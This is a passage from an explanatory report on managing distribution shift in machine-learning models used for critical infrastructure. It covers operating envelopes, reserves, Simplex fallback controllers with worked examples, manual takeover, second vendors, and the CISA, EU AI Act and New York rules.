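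Random labels are an extreme test, because nothing the network learns from one set helps with the next. In a milder test that rearranged each image's pixels, accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points over 100 tasks. Established remedies gave uneven results: resetting inactive units helped somewhat with images but did little for text. Newer work includes *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which proposes controlling how often each unit activates, and *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026).

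Liu and Mou's findings suggest that a slow change in electricity demand threatens plasticity less than the repeated jumps that maintenance causes in an etching machine. For abrupt changes, Liu and Mou suggest gradually raising the share of new data in the training mixture. An operator can also avoid the loss of plasticity by training a new network from scratch at each update, which takes little compute for a small demand model but a lot for a large robot policy.

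## Fallbacks, limits on use and the rules that require them

Detecting a shift and retraining a model both take time, and the plant usually has to keep running in the meantime. Operators can prepare by limiting where they use the model, holding physical reserves, and arranging for a simpler controller or a person to take over. Outside the nuclear sector, the most detailed official advice on these precautions is voluntary.

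### Stating where a model may be used

An operating envelope states the conditions in which tests have shown a model to work and staff may use it. For the heating forecast, the envelope needs limits on customers and equipment, such as the share of homes with heat pumps, as well as on temperature. A temperature range of 0 to 15 °C would have ruled out using the forecast on the evening at −10 °C, but it would still have allowed its use at 5 °C, when the new heat pumps caused errors.

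Someone must be able to check each condition. The company can read a thermometer every evening, but it may learn about new heat pumps only from yearly statistics. An expiry date is a crude substitute that works even if nobody measures the change. After that date, the company must test the model again on recent data before using it. CISA and its partner agencies list changes to a production process among the causes of model drift, so a factory could also require a retest after every change of product or major repair.

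The envelope should also specify what staff do when conditions fall outside it. A factory can switch to inspecting parts by hand, but a grid operator has to keep forecasting demand even in extreme cold. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM still needed a demand forecast for Friday evening. An envelope based on the forecasting system's three years of training data could have included instructions for staff to compare the forecast with older cold days and order more generation.

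### How much reserve a shift uses up

In the earlier reserve example, forecast errors had a standard deviation of 2% of demand and reserves covered errors of up to 6%. If a shift makes forecasts 4% too low on average, the operator needs reserves of 10% to keep the same small chance of a shortfall. At Elliott's peak of 136,000 MW, the extra four percentage points would be about 5,400 MW.

Holding that much extra generation ready all year would be expensive. Linking the reserve to the envelope costs less, because the operator buys the extra generation only when conditions are unfamiliar. But the reserve must be able to run in those conditions. The cold during Winter Storm Elliott disabled reserves by freezing power stations.

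### A simple controller that takes over

Some plants can use a learned controller without proof that it will always work. Engineers pair it with a simple controller whose behaviour they can verify, and a monitor switches between the two. This design, often called a Simplex architecture, works only if the monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the plant.

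Suppose a learned controller sets the cooling of a chemical vessel, and let x be the number of degrees above the target temperature. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so with ordinary cooling the excess grows at a continuous rate of 10% a minute. The backup controller does only one thing, which is to open the cooling valve fully. This removes an extra 2 °C a minute (all the figures are invented):

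change in x per minute = 0.1x − 2

If x is below 20 °C, the vessel cools. If x is above 20 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the open valve can remove it, so no controller using that valve could bring the temperature down.

The monitor has to act well before 20 °C, because time passes between the moment the vessel reaches the threshold and the moment the valve opens. If the threshold is m, the delay is t minutes and the learned controller wrongly leaves the cooling at its ordinary level, the excess at takeover is m × e^(0.1t). The switching rule therefore needs a threshold that satisfies

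m < 20 × e^(−0.1t)

The threshold can be as high as 18 °C for a delay of one minute, but has to be about 7 °C for a delay of ten minutes. The table shows what happens if engineers choose 12 °C.

| Delay | Excess at takeover | Result with the valve fully open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13.3 °C | Back to target after 11 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 16.2 °C | Back to target after 17 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 19.8 °C | Back to target after 45 minutes |
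| 6 minutes | 21.9 °C | Temperature keeps rising |

The backup controller is the same in every row. One more minute of delay turns a slow recovery into a runaway reaction.

The engineers also have to assume that the learned controller will take the worst action it can during the delay. If it can add 1 °C a minute by reducing the ordinary cooling, the longest safe delay for a 12 °C threshold falls from 5.1 minutes to 3.1. They can regain some time by limiting how far the learned controller can close the valve. Lowering the threshold also helps, but it causes more needless takeovers, each of which may interrupt production.

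This monitor checks the temperature, so it works even when the inputs don't resemble the training data or the model's predictions are wrong. That is a large advantage over the methods for detecting shift. The CUSUM chart in the heating example took four evenings to raise an alarm, which is soon enough to start retraining a demand model but too late for a vessel that becomes unrecoverable in five minutes. An out-of-distribution detector could add an earlier warning if its false alarms did not trigger too many takeovers.

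The backup also works only within certain limits. If deposits in the cooling pipes reduce the extra cooling from 2 °C a minute to 1.5, the vessel becomes unrecoverable at 15 °C, and the longest safe delay after reaching 12 °C falls to 2.2 minutes. A thermometer that reads 3 °C too low has a similar effect, because the vessel is already at 15 °C when the monitor records 12. Engineers therefore have to keep testing the valve and the thermometer, even if they verified the switch when the plant was new.

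Once the vessel has cooled, the monitor should not automatically return control to the learned controller. A person should first find out what made it fail, because the same conditions may still be present and the plant could cycle between failure and fallback.

Not every system has a safe action this simple. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but Waymo's stopped cars blocked emergency crews. Projecting a learned power schedule onto the current limits corrects it directly, so the operator doesn't need to wait for signs of trouble and then switch to a fallback.

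### What manual operation needs

Without an automatic backup, a person has to take over, and the time available depends on the physical reserve. Suppose a learned controller runs the pumps that fill a water tower. The tower holds 1,200 cubic metres above its minimum level, and the town uses 400 an hour. If the controller wrongly stops the pumps, staff have three hours before the water reaches that minimum. They need 30 minutes to notice and diagnose the fault, 60 to reach the pumping station and 15 to start the pumps by hand, a total of 105 minutes.

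In an unusual heatwave, the town uses 800 cubic metres an hour and the tower lasts only 90 minutes, so the staff arrive 15 minutes too late. The hot weather may also be the reason the controller failed. A manual fallback that passed its test on an ordinary day can therefore fail in the conditions that make it necessary. A technician who covers several stations may also be needed at all of them at once.

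The 15 minutes at the pumps also depends on staff being in practice. CISA warns that manual skills can be lost but does not give a rate, so a company cannot use the warning to decide how often to hold drills. Such a loss is plausible because operators would get little practice. If a controller handles 99.9% of the hours in a year, people run the plant for about nine hours. Divided among five shifts, that is less than two hours each, and those hours probably include the most difficult conditions.

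The agencies recommend training staff to check a model's output against other sources, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also argue that keeping people in the decision process maintains their training, but this depends on what those people do. Approving a recommendation exercises some judgement but gives no practice in starting a pump by hand.

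Practice does not guarantee good decisions in unfamiliar conditions. PJM's staff adjusted forecasts every day, but they misjudged Saturday's demand during Winter Storm Elliott because they relied on their experience of holidays. Like AI systems, people extrapolate from what they have seen, so drills need to include rare conditions as well as ordinary breakdowns.

### The case for and against a second vendor

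A second model from another supplier protects against a fault that affects only one product. ERCOT relied on such a backup during Winter Storm Elliott, though it was apparently somewhat less accurate. A backup that nobody normally relies on may get less attention and be less accurate when the operator needs it.

The benefit depends on how often the two models fail at the same time. If each fails in 1% of hours and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of hours, or less than one hour a year. If half of each model's failures come from a shared cause, such as weather missing from both training sets, both fail in about 0.5% of hours, or 44 hours a year.

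SPP used several systems but still had a large error during Elliott, because adding a vendor does not add weather records that the region lacks. A second model based on different data or on physical equations would probably protect better than another neural network trained on the same winters.

Suppliers can also depend on the same company further down the chain. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI investment as concentrated in a handful of private companies and adds that AI itself relies on power, water and telecommunications. Two vendors that rent computers from the same cloud provider could therefore fail together, and a power cut could disable software that a utility needs to restore power. CISA advises operators to ask vendors whether their products can run on site without continuous internet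 access.

Comparing two models can also reveal a problem before either fails completely, much as PJM could have spotted trouble from market bids during Winter Storm Fern. But disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and models that share a blind spot may agree on the wrong answer. The operator also has to maintain, monitor and retrain both. A small utility might do better to spend the money on a larger reserve or regular drills.

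### What the rules require

CISA's guidance offers advice, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act imposes general duties, and a New York order of September 2026 requires disclosure. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describe the New York order.

| | CISA's guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New York's order |
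|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | No | Yes, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Yes, for the state's utilities |
| Changing conditions | Warns of model drift and advises regular updates and validation | Consistent performance throughout the system's life | Regulators name "functional brittleness" as a risk |
| Monitoring | Log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for safe behaviour | Suppliers collect and analyse performance data during use | Utilities list their AI systems and report twice a year |
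| Fallback | Revert to older automation or manual control below set thresholds | Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness | Utilities disclose their protocols for the regulator to evaluate |

The guidance is the most specific about fallbacks. CISA asks operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to have emergency procedures that include ways to bypass or replace the AI. It also advises them to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features. Vendors that find signs a product can give improper advice should tell their customers. All of this is voluntary, according to a disclaimer at the end.

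The agencies suggest abandoning a model when its outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds, but they do not explain how to choose those thresholds, and in the vessel example switching at that point could be too late. Their sample assessment, of a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. But it includes no test of whether the predictions remain reliable after the generator starts running under a different load. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

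The EU's AI Act has legal force but is less precise. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. By that description, a system that monitors water pressure is high-risk, but one that forecasts electricity demand may not be, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a power cut.

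Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment. It sets no figure for accuracy or robustness and no maximum delay before a backup takes over. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Article 13 comes closest to requiring an operating envelope, because suppliers must state the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. If a supplier measures accuracy only on held-out data, the stated figure could still be a poor guide to the system's accuracy when conditions change.

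Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and check that they still comply with the law. A supplier can compare many customers, so it could detect drift that a single plant would miss. However, it needs data from those customers, and some outcomes become known late or never. The plant's staff also usually know about a new product or a replaced part before the supplier does.

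On 17 September, New York's regulators ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit an inventory of every use of AI, along with their policies and procedures, within 60 days. Utility Dive reports that the state's Public Service Commission will judge those procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The phrase leaves open which framework applies and whether it covers shifts in operating conditions. According to WXXI News, the Commission will use the submissions to decide what further regulation it needs.

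The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A literal reading would include the straight line in the heating example. This breadth is useful in an inventory, because simple models can also fail outside their training data, but detailed requirements for every listed system would be very burdensome.

Connecticut may conduct a similar review. Its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for one in October 2026, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each system, including how closely people oversee it and which outside vendors are involved. The vendor information could show whether several utilities depend on the same product. So far the review is only a request. The attorney general's office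 says the public cannot find out how widely the state's utilities use AI.

### Whether strict requirements keep useful tools out

Requirements also have drawbacks, and keeping an old system carries risk. If a rule delays a tool that would have caught a failing transformer, the public suffers the consequences. ERCOT argues that learned models can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers. The National Academies cite an engineering society's 2021 assessment that gave US infrastructure a C−, and they list many further uses for AI, including predicting how much demand response a grid will need and managing levees in time for a flood.

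NERC, the North American grid's reliability body, has also emphasised AI's benefits. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy, focus on how AI could support reliability while the grid changes rapidly. NERC also writes mandatory reliability standards, but these comments impose no duties on drift, monitoring or fallback. The National Academies' report, which sets out a research agenda, is not binding either.

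The objection is strongest against rules that treat every model alike. A tool that suggests which transformer to inspect first does not need a verified backup controller, because engineers can ignore its advice and return to their old schedule. CISA similarly suggests handling AI recommendations through a plant's existing procedures for approving changes, but urges caution when AI directly influences control. It also tells operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they adopt AI. A small water company that cannot afford monitoring and drills may do better to keep its existing pump controls.

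Pendleton and colleagues argue that once AI is embedded in critical systems, protective measures will be much more expensive and people will have fewer opportunities to intervene. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. Those problems come mostly from deliberate attacks, so the comparison is little help in estimating how often models will fail under new conditions. It is more persuasive about cost, because a company can add a manual valve or a bypass far more cheaply while building a plant than after removing the old controls and reassigning the people who knew how to use them.

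A good fallback can also allow operators to use helpful AI tools that would otherwise be too hard to prove safe. If a simple controller can take over from a neural network, the operator has to prove that the controller and the switch work, which is far easier than proving that the network will never fail. This approach suits a cooling valve better than a demand forecast, which has no safe state to return to. People who use forecasts still have to rely on reserves and on staff who notice early that conditions are unfamiliar.
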